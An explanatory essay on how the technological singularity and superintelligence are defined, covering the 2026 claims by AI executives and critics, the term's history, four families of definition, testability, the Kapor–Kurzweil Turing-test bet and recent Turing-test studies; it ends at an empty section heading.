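# Defining the technological singularity by capability: which definitions can be tested, and whether surpassed humans become dispensable

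## What the technological singularity means and who says it has begun

The technological singularity, as newspapers loosely use the term, is a hypothetical event in which machines surpass human intelligence and technical progress then outpaces people's ability to predict or control it. Scholars and engineers have given the term narrower and conflicting meanings for more than sixty years. These differences began to matter to a wider public in 2026, when several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had already started.

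Their announcements also use a few other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means a system whose abilities far exceed those of the most gifted people. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI systems. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on a threshold for AGI or superintelligence, or on how to measure progress towards either.

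### The declarations of 2026

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the most widely reported claim that the singularity has begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. The remarks quoted in the press don't define the term, and journalists supplied their own definitions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he meant a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) defines it as the point where AI-driven progress accelerates beyond people's ability to reliably predict or control it. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* gives AI overtaking human intelligence as the first condition. These definitions differ because a machine might improve itself from a low starting point without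 having overtaken anyone, and a machine that had overtaken everyone might still have quite predictable effects.

Altman's other remarks narrow the meaning only a little. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reported that he described AI as advancing along an exponential curve with no single moment that stands out as the tipping point. But an exponential curve has the same doubling time throughout, so its shape cannot show where a singularity begins, and Altman would need another criterion. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he had written that "the takeoff has started" while calling digital superintelligence close, which suggests he thinks the singularity can begin before superintelligence is achieved.

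Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, apparently believes the singularity has begun. On 22 November, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI, Claude, he wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. El Cronista (2026) noted that Musk did not say which model he meant and offered no specific evidence in the post. He still claims more than Altman does, namely that superintelligence is here and that the singularity comes with it.

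Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered the same day. If this was superintelligence, he wrote, it was odd that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning a car that can drive itself in any situation. He noted that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. According to NDTV, other users objected that teenagers have been learning for 17 years before those 20 hours, and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. The first objection weakens LeCun's comparison of learning speeds, but the second doesn't refute his point about level 5, since a car can carry customers on some roads without being able to drive on all of them.

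Musk and LeCun could agree on every fact here and still disagree about the conclusion, because Musk was considering a problem that no mathematician had solved, while LeCun was considering things that ordinary teenagers and children do. Unlike Musk, LeCun named tests, but they can only provide evidence against superintelligence. Failure at driving, for example, would count against the claim that a machine surpasses people at everything, but success would not be evidence that it is superintelligent.

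Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the same proof as evidence that machines were becoming smarter than the best human experts. He named specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation as the remaining problems. He also said that AI research could become automated and that superhuman capabilities might follow. On his account, machines may already reason better than the experts, but the decisive change is still to come.

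Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had used a more cautious image in May, when he closed Google's annual developer conference by placing humanity in "the foothills of the singularity". Asked about it afterwards, he said he took "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in", according to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because being in the foothills implies that the singularity is still ahead. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reported that he returned to the image in July and estimated the impact of AGI at "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed".

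Hassabis has proposed a concrete test for AGI but no comparable one for the singularity. 程 (2026) describes his "Einstein test" for AGI in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Developers would give a system only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could derive, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. A system that passed would have shown highly original thought.

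In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "the singularity is here." He described a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the better infrastructure supports more capable AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he pointed to AI's rapid progress on hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology. That progress is evidence of ability but weaker evidence for the loop, which requires each round of discoveries to speed up the next, and Clark himself expected science in general to speed up in "the coming years". He also presented an extreme scenario in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, an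 increase of 43 per cent, or roughly 9 per cent a year over four years.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has taken the opposite side. He dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation and invention, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, which drew on a Business Insider report, though this indirect account may not accurately convey his words or meaning. He similarly told Axios (2026) that he wanted "science fiction" about AI kept out of policy in Washington. Yet Huang also said in 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI", which Tom's Guide used as a headline. These views are consistent if AGI means rough equality with people and the singularity means something well beyond it.

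The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, complained in July that as far as he knew, none of the executives had said what they meant by the singularity. He therefore tried several definitions in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He argued that people can still switch the systems off, so growth has not escaped human control, and that people have not merged with AI through brain implants or lost the ability to look ahead. To judge whether machines outdo the best humans, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier. By his own count, current AI could do no more than two, though he made that count before the mathematical results that impressed Musk and Wang in November. He also cited companies that were rehiring staff after AI-related cuts. Rehiring is evidence about whether firms can manage without workers, which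 is a separate question from whether a machine has passed some level of ability.

### Where the term comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described a conversation with John von Neumann, who had died the year before. They had talked about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was bringing to human life. Ulam wrote that this acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. His sentence is about the pace of change and a break in history, and does not mention intelligent machines.

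In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities, though he did not use the word "singularity". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

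Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two ideas. In a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, he argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, they will face a transition as hard to see through as the centre of a black hole. In a longer essay in 1993, he expected the technical means to create such intelligences within thirty years. According to Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, Vinge thought the event deserved the name because people would have to discard their old models and live under new rules. His singularity thus has a cause, greater-than-human intelligence, and a consequence, the failure of prediction, though later writers have often kept only one of the two.

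### Four families of definition

Most definitions in use today fall into four families. Under a **level definition**, the singularity occurs when machines reach a stated ability relative to humans. Under a **self-improvement definition**, it occurs when machines improve machines well enough for each improvement to help produce the next. Under a **growth definition**, it occurs when economic growth passes a stated rate or keeps accelerating. Under an **unpredictability definition**, it is the point beyond which people cannot foresee events.

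The speakers of 2026 divide among these families roughly as follows.

| Speaker | What he said about it | Family implied | Test reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A period already under way, with no tipping point | Unclear | None |
| Musk | Superintelligence has arrived, and the singularity with it | Level | None |
| LeCun | Superintelligence has not arrived | Level | Level-5 driving; a robot with a child's skills |
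| Hassabis | An era, with humanity in its foothills | Unclear; his forecasts of pace lean towards growth | None for the singularity; the Einstein test for AGI |
| Clark | A feedback loop has begun | Self-improvement, with a growth scenario | None |
| Huang | Speculation | None | None |

Clark fits his row imperfectly, since the loop he describes includes human researchers. In his slides, the economist Korinek describes recursive self-improvement more strictly, as the stage at which advanced models can train even better descendants. He calls it a tipping point beyond which progress may accelerate, and he lists the singularity among the related concepts that "may soon follow". He thus treats self-improvement as a possible route to the singularity. Achieving self-improvement would not by itself show that the singularity had occurred.

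The same future can count as a singularity under one family of definitions and not under another. Suppose that in 2040 a company releases a system that answers every question in science, law, medicine and engineering better than the best human specialist. A more powerful successor would need a new kind of chip factory, which takes ten years to build. The system also rewrites its own software, but each revision improves it less than the one before, so progress slows after the launch. Hospitals and ministries adopt it about as fast as they adopted earlier software, and the law requires a human signature on its decisions. The economy grows by 3 per cent a year, and forecasters' predictions are no less accurate than before.

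Under a level definition that compares machines with the best experts at intellectual work, the singularity has happened in this imagined world, but under the other three definitions it has not. Good might object that a machine which excels at every intellectual activity must be able to design its own successor. The imagined machine can, but it lacks the factory, and each redesign brings too small a gain to make the next one faster. Whether real machines would face such limits depends on engineering and economics, and can't be inferred from Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

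Conversely, a system could be very bad at law, medicine and conversation but very good at designing AI systems, each of which designs a better one in less time than the last. While that continues, the singularity has begun under a self-improvement definition, even though no machine in the series has yet matched an ordinary person in every area.

### Do the families share a core?

Eden (2016) thinks the accounts have more in common than this suggests. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, he concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. He drew on a collection of essays he had helped edit, in which critics answered each contributor.

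He defines superintelligence as minds so far beyond human ones that intelligence tests no longer measure anything useful about them. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which he compares to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing.

The best argument for treating these as one idea is that each would cause the next. Superintelligent machines would speed up research, and if research sped up enough, the world would change too fast for old expectations to hold. The three features would then arrive together, so it would matter little which of them a definition mentions. Good and Vinge both described some version of this sequence.

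Eden's terms are broad enough to cover accounts that disagree. In his own survey, acceleration may concern intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy through a system. Two writers can therefore both predict acceleration but mean different quantities, one of which accelerates while the other grows steadily. Discontinuity covers changes that take anywhere from a few hours to decades. An earlier version of the list omitted superintelligence because Eden and his co-editors took it to be implied. The restriction to "careful" accounts could also be a problem, since it would be easy to call an account careless for lacking one of the three terms.

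Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Eden counts among those who developed the concept, argued in 2007 that the main definitions conflict. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the term, extends present trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman machines. That fits poorly with Good's sudden intelligence explosion and with Vinge's view that nobody can forecast what happens after they arrive.

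Eden also notes that some authors expect superintelligence in machines, while others expect it in people who have enhanced themselves with technology. He blames much of the confusion in public debate on writers who mix the two. In the second scenario, the superior minds are human descendants, so a comparison between machines and people no longer describes the event.

His formula therefore works better as a list of the elements found in the literature than as a way of uniting them. Readers can still use it to see which elements a particular claim leaves out. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden presents as a powerful critic, accepts superintelligence and acceleration but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank the next step above earlier leaps in complexity. Altman uses the term "singularity" for a single exponential curve with no tipping point, which Chaisson could accept.

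## What makes a definition of the singularity testable

A definition of the singularity can set a clear threshold and still leave a forecast that nobody can refute. Elon Musk's statement that superintelligence has arrived is about the present, so observers need a threshold that they would recognise if a machine reached it. Vernor Vinge made a thirty-year forecast in 1993, and checking it also requires knowing what would have proved him wrong.

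### Claims that observers can confirm but never refute

The claim that machines will some day surpass us can't be refuted, because it sets no deadline. If no machine has surpassed people by 2500, a believer can still answer that the day hasn't come yet. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the philosopher Karl Popper called a statement such as "there are white ravens" strictly existential, because it sets no limits of place or time. Finding one white raven would prove the statement, but nobody can refute it, since that would require searching the whole world, past and future. A single white raven would also refute a law such as "all ravens are black", which no search can prove.

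The forecast about machines has the same form as the statement about white ravens. It can't be refuted, because nobody can finish searching the future. Adding "by 2045" limits the search. If no machine has passed the threshold by 1 January 2046, the forecast was false. Popper called statements about limited regions of space and time "singular", and observation can confirm or refute them. Musk's claim is also singular, because it concerns machines that exist in 2026. It doesn't need a date, but observers can't test it because he didn't state a threshold.

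A threshold without a date is still useful. Popper didn't regard unfalsifiable claims as meaningless, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, and he thought some could become testable later, as Copernicus's theory of a sun-centred universe did. A clear threshold lets people check each new machine against it. It also separates what machines can do from how soon they will do it, so a forecaster who gets the date wrong by ten years may still be right about the machines. But without a date, a machine's failure to meet the threshold can't refute the prediction. Yann LeCun's examples of driving and household skills are evidence against Musk's claim about 2026, but not against a claim that machines will reach the threshold some day.

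Popper wrote that an existential claim can also be made testable by attaching it to a theory. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. The bare claim that the element existed had given them little idea what to look for. A comparable theory of superintelligence would predict what weaker machines will do first, and roughly when, so that people could find errors in the theory before superintelligence arrived.

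A predicted date for the singularity is a weak test if the forecaster can change it at will. When astronomers found Uranus off its predicted path, they supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper accepted this way of saving a theory because it led to a new prediction that could fail. He objected to revisions that led to no such prediction, and he accused Marxists of making them after capitalism failed to collapse on schedule. Moving the singularity from 2045 to 2065 is the acceptable kind of revision only if the forecaster gives a reason for the delay that other people can check.

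In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin compares superhuman AI to fusion power because both stay 20 years away. He attached the comparison to his 2005 review of a book by Ray Kurzweil, but it fits Kurzweil badly. Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045 in that book and kept the date in a 2024 sequel, as Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports, so his predicted date was 21 years closer in 2026 than in 2005.

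Vinge's forecast shows that a date alone doesn't make a claim testable either. His thirty-year deadline passed in 2023. A sceptic can point out that no machine then exceeded people in general. A defender can reply that Vinge forecast only the technical means, and that the chips and training methods of 2023 might have been enough if someone had used them well. Without an agreed test for the means, there is no way to tell which of them is right.

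### Five questions for any definition

Anyone who meets a new definition of the singularity can find out how testable it is by asking five questions.

1. What do observers measure?
2. Against whom do they compare the machine? These people are the **comparator**.
3. What value passes?
4. Who judges, and when?
5. What would count as failure?

A definition that names the measurement, the passing value and the judge is an **operational definition**. It lets observers agree on whether a machine has satisfied it, even if they disagree about much else. Naming the judge matters most for forecasts, because it tells a forecaster when to concede that a prediction was wrong. Definitions based on self-improvement can meet these requirements too, as can those based on a level of capability. For self-improvement, the measurement could be a statistical estimate of how strongly progress speeds up further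 progress.

Demis Hassabis's Einstein test for AGI does well on the first two questions, because the test is whether a system can derive what Einstein discovered in 1905. But the reported version doesn't specify how closely the derivation must match his papers, who would decide whether the training data contained hints, or how many failed attempts should count against the system.

A test can give a precise result that all observers agree on and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term **construct validity** for how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and the best-specified forecast in this field has a problem with construct validity.

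### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

The forecast is about the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its familiar form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing began with a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

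Later writers often say that a machine meets Turing's criterion if interrogators identify it no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. Unlike his criterion, the prediction gave a date and a percentage, so it could turn out to be wrong.

Kurzweil has long expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. He says that when he first gave that date in 1999, Stanford held a conference of a thousand people to discuss it, and they expected it to take a century. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on this, administered by the Long Now Foundation, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kapor's side reads: "By 2029 no computer – or machine intelligence – will have passed the Turing test." Because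 the two men's claims contradict each other and the bet has a deadline, one of them will lose.

Turing did not specify how long the interrogation should last or how expert the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules that fill most of these gaps. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his representative, Kapor or his representative, and a third member chosen by those two, or by the foundation if they can't agree. The committee appoints three human judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer and must be unknown to the judges, even by reputation.

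Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, so a single trial involves eight hours of interviews per judge and 24 hours in total. A full session has at least three trials. The foils and the computer all try to seem human, and all may invent a life story.

The computer must then satisfy two conditions. At least two of the three judges must vote that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the foils. A computer that all three judges voted human would still fail if each ranked it third most human, but it would pass if each ranked it second most human.

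The rules also define a "human" as a biological person whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether an implant or an external computer, and whose genes have not been engineered beyond the human level of 2001. Without that clause, the merging of people and machines that Kurzweil expects could have undermined the bet, because a foil with an AI implant would be a very different opponent.

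Kurzweil required at least three trials per session but didn't specify how many the computer must pass. Suppose a computer convinces any one judge 30 per cent of the time, and the judges decide independently. It would fool at least two of the three judges in about 22 per cent of trials. Over three trials, it would have a 52 per cent chance of doing this at least once, but only a 1 per cent chance of doing it all three times. These figures ignore the ranking. The committee can settle how many passes are required in its detailed rules, and it needs to do so before the result is known.

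The rules are specific enough for forecasters to put odds on the outcome. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and as of October 2025 the 525 participants gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

### The short Turing tests of 2025

By then, Jones and Bergen (2025) had already published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. In each round, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system side by side, then decided which was the person. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of its rounds and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent.

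Both results depended on telling the models to answer as a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and doesn't know very much. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of the time when it was given only some background information and the task of convincing the interrogator. Jones and Bergen don't think the dependence on a persona matters much, since a developer could train a model to behave that way permanently. That seems right for imitation, but the 73 per cent still describes a model together with a well-chosen prompt.

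A machine could pass this test and still lose the bet, as the answers to the five questions show.

| Question | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| What observers measure | Votes on whether each candidate is human, and a ranking of four candidates | Which of two partners the interrogator takes for human |
| Comparator | Three unenhanced people whom the judges don't know | A fellow student or another paid participant |
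| Passing value | Two of three votes, and a median rank level with two foils | A win rate not significantly below 50 per cent |
| Judge and time | Three appointed judges, two hours per candidate | Students and online participants, up to five minutes for both partners |
| Failure | No pass by the end of 2029 | A win rate significantly below 50 per cent |

The median conversation in the 2025 study had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12 per cent tested their partners' knowledge or reasoning. A two-hour test with a committee-appointed judge would probably produce different results.

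Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested how much the conditions matter by putting one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, through an easy test and a harder one. In the easy test, participants chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the harder one, they had five minutes with a person and the model side by side. The researchers also screened out inattentive participants with a quiz and paid both the tester and the human partner a bonus for a correct answer. When the model had instructions to act human, testers identified it 44 per cent of the time in the easy test and 71 per cent in the harder one. Without those instructions, the figures were 68 and 93 per cent.

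The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret. Each condition had only 29 to 41 judgements, and the researchers changed the length, layout and rewards together. In the easy test the partner was always a machine, so a tester who suspected everybody would have scored 100 per cent, whereas in the harder test the same tester would still have had to choose between two partners. The model was also very small by 2025 standards, so its failure doesn't show that GPT-4.5 would have failed.

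Rahimov and colleagues criticise the earlier research more persuasively, arguing that a machine taking the test can at best be indistinguishable from a person, so a score above 50 per cent suggests that something is wrong with the experiment. They made this point about a previous study by Jones and Bergen, but it applies equally to the 73 per cent score. Jones and Bergen treat a score above 50 per cent as stronger evidence of success, because interrogators who merely guessed would produce 50 per cent. Both interpretations can be right, because the score rules out pure guessing but also shows that interrogators relied on misleading cues, which led them to systematically mistake real people for machines.

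The results for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, support the same conclusion. Interrogators judged it to be the human in 23 per cent of its rounds, and Jones and Bergen found that many chose it because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

In the same study, one of the best signs that a partner was human was that the partner didn't know something, so a machine that knows far more than any person has to hide it to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to seem human. The Kapor–Kurzweil test therefore has a problem of construct validity, because a superintelligent machine that didn't imitate a person would fail it, and a machine of ordinary ability that imitated people well might pass.

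Longer interviews give judges time to set problems that imitation alone can't solve, which reduces this weakness but doesn't remove it. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) mentions other complaints, including that the test is hard to standardise and is a limited proxy for general intelligence. Developers have largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes a *Science* article whose authors argue that the test's focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI and superintelligence.

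Kurzweil's bet is a good test of a narrower claim than the one that interests most people. If he wins, a machine will have matched ordinary people at conversation under close questioning, but the bet won't show whether it surpasses them.

### Kurzweil's claim for 2045

Kurzweil's forecast of the singularity itself is much looser. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) quotes him as dating it to 2045 and calling it a deep and disruptive transformation of human capabilities. He expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect people's minds to computers, and he has said that intelligence will grow a millionfold by then.

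The claim is harder to refute than the bet, even though it has a date, because "deep and disruptive" has no threshold. In 2045, an admirer and a critic could look at the same world and disagree about whether the transformation was deep enough. "A millionfold" also has no unit. If it refers to the computing power available to one person, engineers could check it, though a person with a million times the computing power wouldn't necessarily be a million times better at anything. If it refers to the ability to solve problems, no existing test has a scale on which a millionfold increase makes sense.

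Kurzweil also leaves the standard of comparison unclear. In the bet, he compares a machine with unenhanced people. But he expects people and machines to have merged by 2045, so he may be comparing the people of that year with earlier generations. He named no judge either. RIA Novosti reports his claim that his predictions come true 86 per cent of the time, but that figure depends heavily on who decides what a loosely worded prediction meant.

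His two dates are connected, however, so critics can get some evidence about the second before 2045. In his 2005 book he argued that hardware and software able to emulate human intelligence would let computers pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that this claim appears to have the same justification as his date for the singularity. If Kapor wins in 2029, that shared reasoning will have failed once, and 2045 should seem less likely. A win for Kurzweil would lend the reasoning some support but would not be evidence for robots in the brain.

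### The "formal metric" of 2019

Kurzweil's 2045 claim is vague in ordinary language, but a numerical claim can be just as vague, and the vagueness is harder to notice. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) complained in *The Advent of Technological Singularity* that earlier writers had offered only opinions about the singularity. They presented a metric intended to measure objectively how far the singularity's arrival had progressed, and reported a value of 0.834.

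They began with nine abilities they associated with general intelligence: holism (combining simpler intelligent elements into a higher intelligence), problem solving, learning, creativity, the search for purposes, reasoning, initiative in finding interesting problems, overcoming apparent contradictions, and resolving ambiguous language. They used seven milestones as evidence. Machines had beaten champions at chess, Go, poker and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, found an unexpected strategy in the video game *Breakout*, taught themselves Go from scratch, and proved an open mathematical conjecture.

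The researchers gave each ability a starting probability of 0.5, reasoning that no theorem or law of nature rules it out. They then used Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities after each milestone and averaged the nine results.

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. It is easiest to follow in odds, where a probability of 0.75 becomes odds of 3 to 1:

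new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol raised the probability assigned to holism from 0.75 to 0.923. This multiplied the odds by 4, from 3:1 to 12:1. Lara and colleagues don't report the two probabilities behind the multiplier, but 0.8 and 0.2 would produce it. Other steps in their table fit 0.9 and 0.1, 0.85 and 0.15, or 0.6 and 0.4. Some pair of numbers that sum to one can produce any multiplier, but these pairs are all round numbers, so the researchers seem to have chosen the first probability and subtracted it from one to get the second.

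Bayes' rule doesn't justify that subtraction. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that AlphaGo wins and the probability that it doesn't must sum to one. The probability that it wins if the hypothesis is false has to be estimated separately. Perhaps a program with no general intelligence also had a good chance of winning at Go. If that chance was 0.8 too, the multiplier is 1 and the probability of holism stays at 0.75. If it was 0.7, the probability of holism rises to about 0.77.

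Lara and colleagues cite the correct principle, the mathematician George Polya's observation that a result adds almost no support to a hypothesis if people would have expected it even with the hypothesis false. But they calculate a milestone's probability without the hypothesis by subtracting its probability under the hypothesis from one. This defeats the principle, because any milestone that seems likely under the hypothesis automatically becomes unlikely without it. They also selected only successes as evidence, so the score could only rise.

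If general intelligence requires all nine abilities, averaging their probabilities also overstates how likely it is. Two of the abilities, initiative and overcoming contradictions, stayed at 0.5 because no milestone bore on them, so the probability of having all nine can't exceed 0.5. If the abilities were independent, it would be the product of the nine figures, or about 0.14. The average is higher because near-certainty about problem solving offsets complete ignorance about initiative. The average would also have been 0.5 before anyone had built a computer, because each ability starts at 0.5 when there is no evidence about it.

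The meaning of the number also changes. At the start of the paper it is meant to measure current progress towards the singularity, in the table of results it is the probability of the singularity, and in the conclusions it is an 83 per cent chance that AGI "will come true". But the researchers had earlier called AGI only a necessary condition for the singularity, so AGI must be at least as probable as the singularity and could be more probable. The probability that the singularity will arrive also doesn't measure how much progress has been made towards it.

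They add that the figure implies no date, so their conclusion is another claim about "some day". By contrast, the 85 per cent chance that forecasters gave Kurzweil of winning his bet can be scored on 1 January 2030.

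## Better than humans: which humans, at which tasks

A level definition compares machines with people, so its threshold depends on which people it refers to, which tasks count and how large a lead the machine needs. The Kapor–Kurzweil bet specifies all three for one ability, imitating a person in conversation. The best-known definitions of superhuman intelligence cover far more abilities in a sentence or two, and machines could meet two of them years apart because of small differences in wording.

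### Good, Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom

In a 1965 essay (listed in some bibliographies as Good 1966), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine must beat the best chess player at chess and the best chemist at chemistry, although no single person is both. It must do so at every intellectual activity and by a wide margin, though Good did not say how wide.

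Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote only of "greater than human intelligence", without specifying which humans, at which tasks, or by how much. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, takes a similar phrase from Vinge's 1983 article to mean an AI that exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. That is stricter than Vinge's wording, since a mind could be more intelligent than ours overall and still be worse at some tasks. Vinge also thought the superhuman intellect might be a computer network together with its users, a person very closely connected to a computer, or a person whom biologists had improved, rather than a machine alone.

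Vinge distinguished two ways of being superhuman. A "weakly" superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. A "strongly" superhuman mind is better in some way other than speed, which he found hard to describe. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

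The philosopher David Chalmers doesn't count speed at all. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so Vinge's weakly superhuman mind would be no more intelligent than a person. He defines three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

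These definitions need a scale that assigns mice, people and machines a value for intelligence. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the cleverest person scores 100. If "as far beyond" means an equal difference, AI++ begins at 199. If it means an equal ratio, AI++ begins at 10,000. Chalmers acknowledges that an argument for an intelligence explosion may work on one scale and fail on a logarithmic version of it, so he accepts only scales that fit people's intuitions about intelligence well enough. But few people have any intuition about how many times cleverer a person is than a mouse, so many scales still qualify.

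In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows some exceptions, and "of interest" excludes trivial domains but leaves open whose interest counts. Brundage (2015), in a review of the book, paraphrased the definition as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence "in virtually all areas". This version is stricter because it drops "of interest", so trivial areas count too.

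| Definition | Comparator | Range | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far surpasses |
| Vinge's greater-than-human intelligence | Humans, not specified further | Not specified | Greater |
| Chalmers's AI | The average human | One overall measure of intelligence | At least equal |
| Chalmers's AI+ | The most intelligent human | One overall measure of intelligence | Greater |
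| Chalmers's AI++ | The most intelligent human | One overall measure of intelligence | As great as that person's lead over a mouse |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans, not specified further | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds |

### Which humans

Chess shows how much it can matter which humans machines are compared with. Vinge noted in 1993 that programs could already play better than almost all humans, but no program beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Machines therefore passed the typical person at chess at least four years before they passed the best player.

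A typical person is also an odd standard for specialised work. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a public opinion survey by a research centre for AI policy, compares machines with "the median human (today) at each task". The median adult cannot translate Finnish into Korean or read an X-ray, so a machine with a little skill at either would pass. Driving is a harder test, because many adults have practised it for years. Comparing machines with the typical qualified worker would avoid this problem but make the test harder for almost every profession.

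Chalmers's AI+ has to surpass only the "most intelligent human", which is a lower standard than Good's. The person who scores highest overall might not be the best in the world at anything, so a machine could qualify as AI+ and still lose to a grandmaster at chess and to a specialist at chemistry. Either loss would disqualify it under Good's definition.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher standard still, describing an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". People achieve much more together than alone. For example, no engineer could design and build an airliner single-handed, but a company can, so a machine better than every one of the company's engineers might still be worse than the company.

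Machines can work together too, so the definition should also say how many copies of the machine take part. According to Klainerman, OpenAI reportedly used as many as 10,000 AI agents, and computing worth many millions of dollars, on its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A comparison favours the side with far more members, as it would if all those agents were compared with one mathematician.

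Tools make it harder to define human performance. Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test from 1993. If a person with a workstation counts as superhuman, and a written test is the measure, people had passed the threshold before Vinge's essay appeared. If that combination counts as human, machines must beat people who have computers, and the standard rises whenever the computers improve. Chalmers avoids this problem by fixing the baseline at current human standards and counting people with brain implants as artificial. The rules of Kurzweil's bet exclude enhanced people for much the same reason.

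### Which tasks, and at what cost

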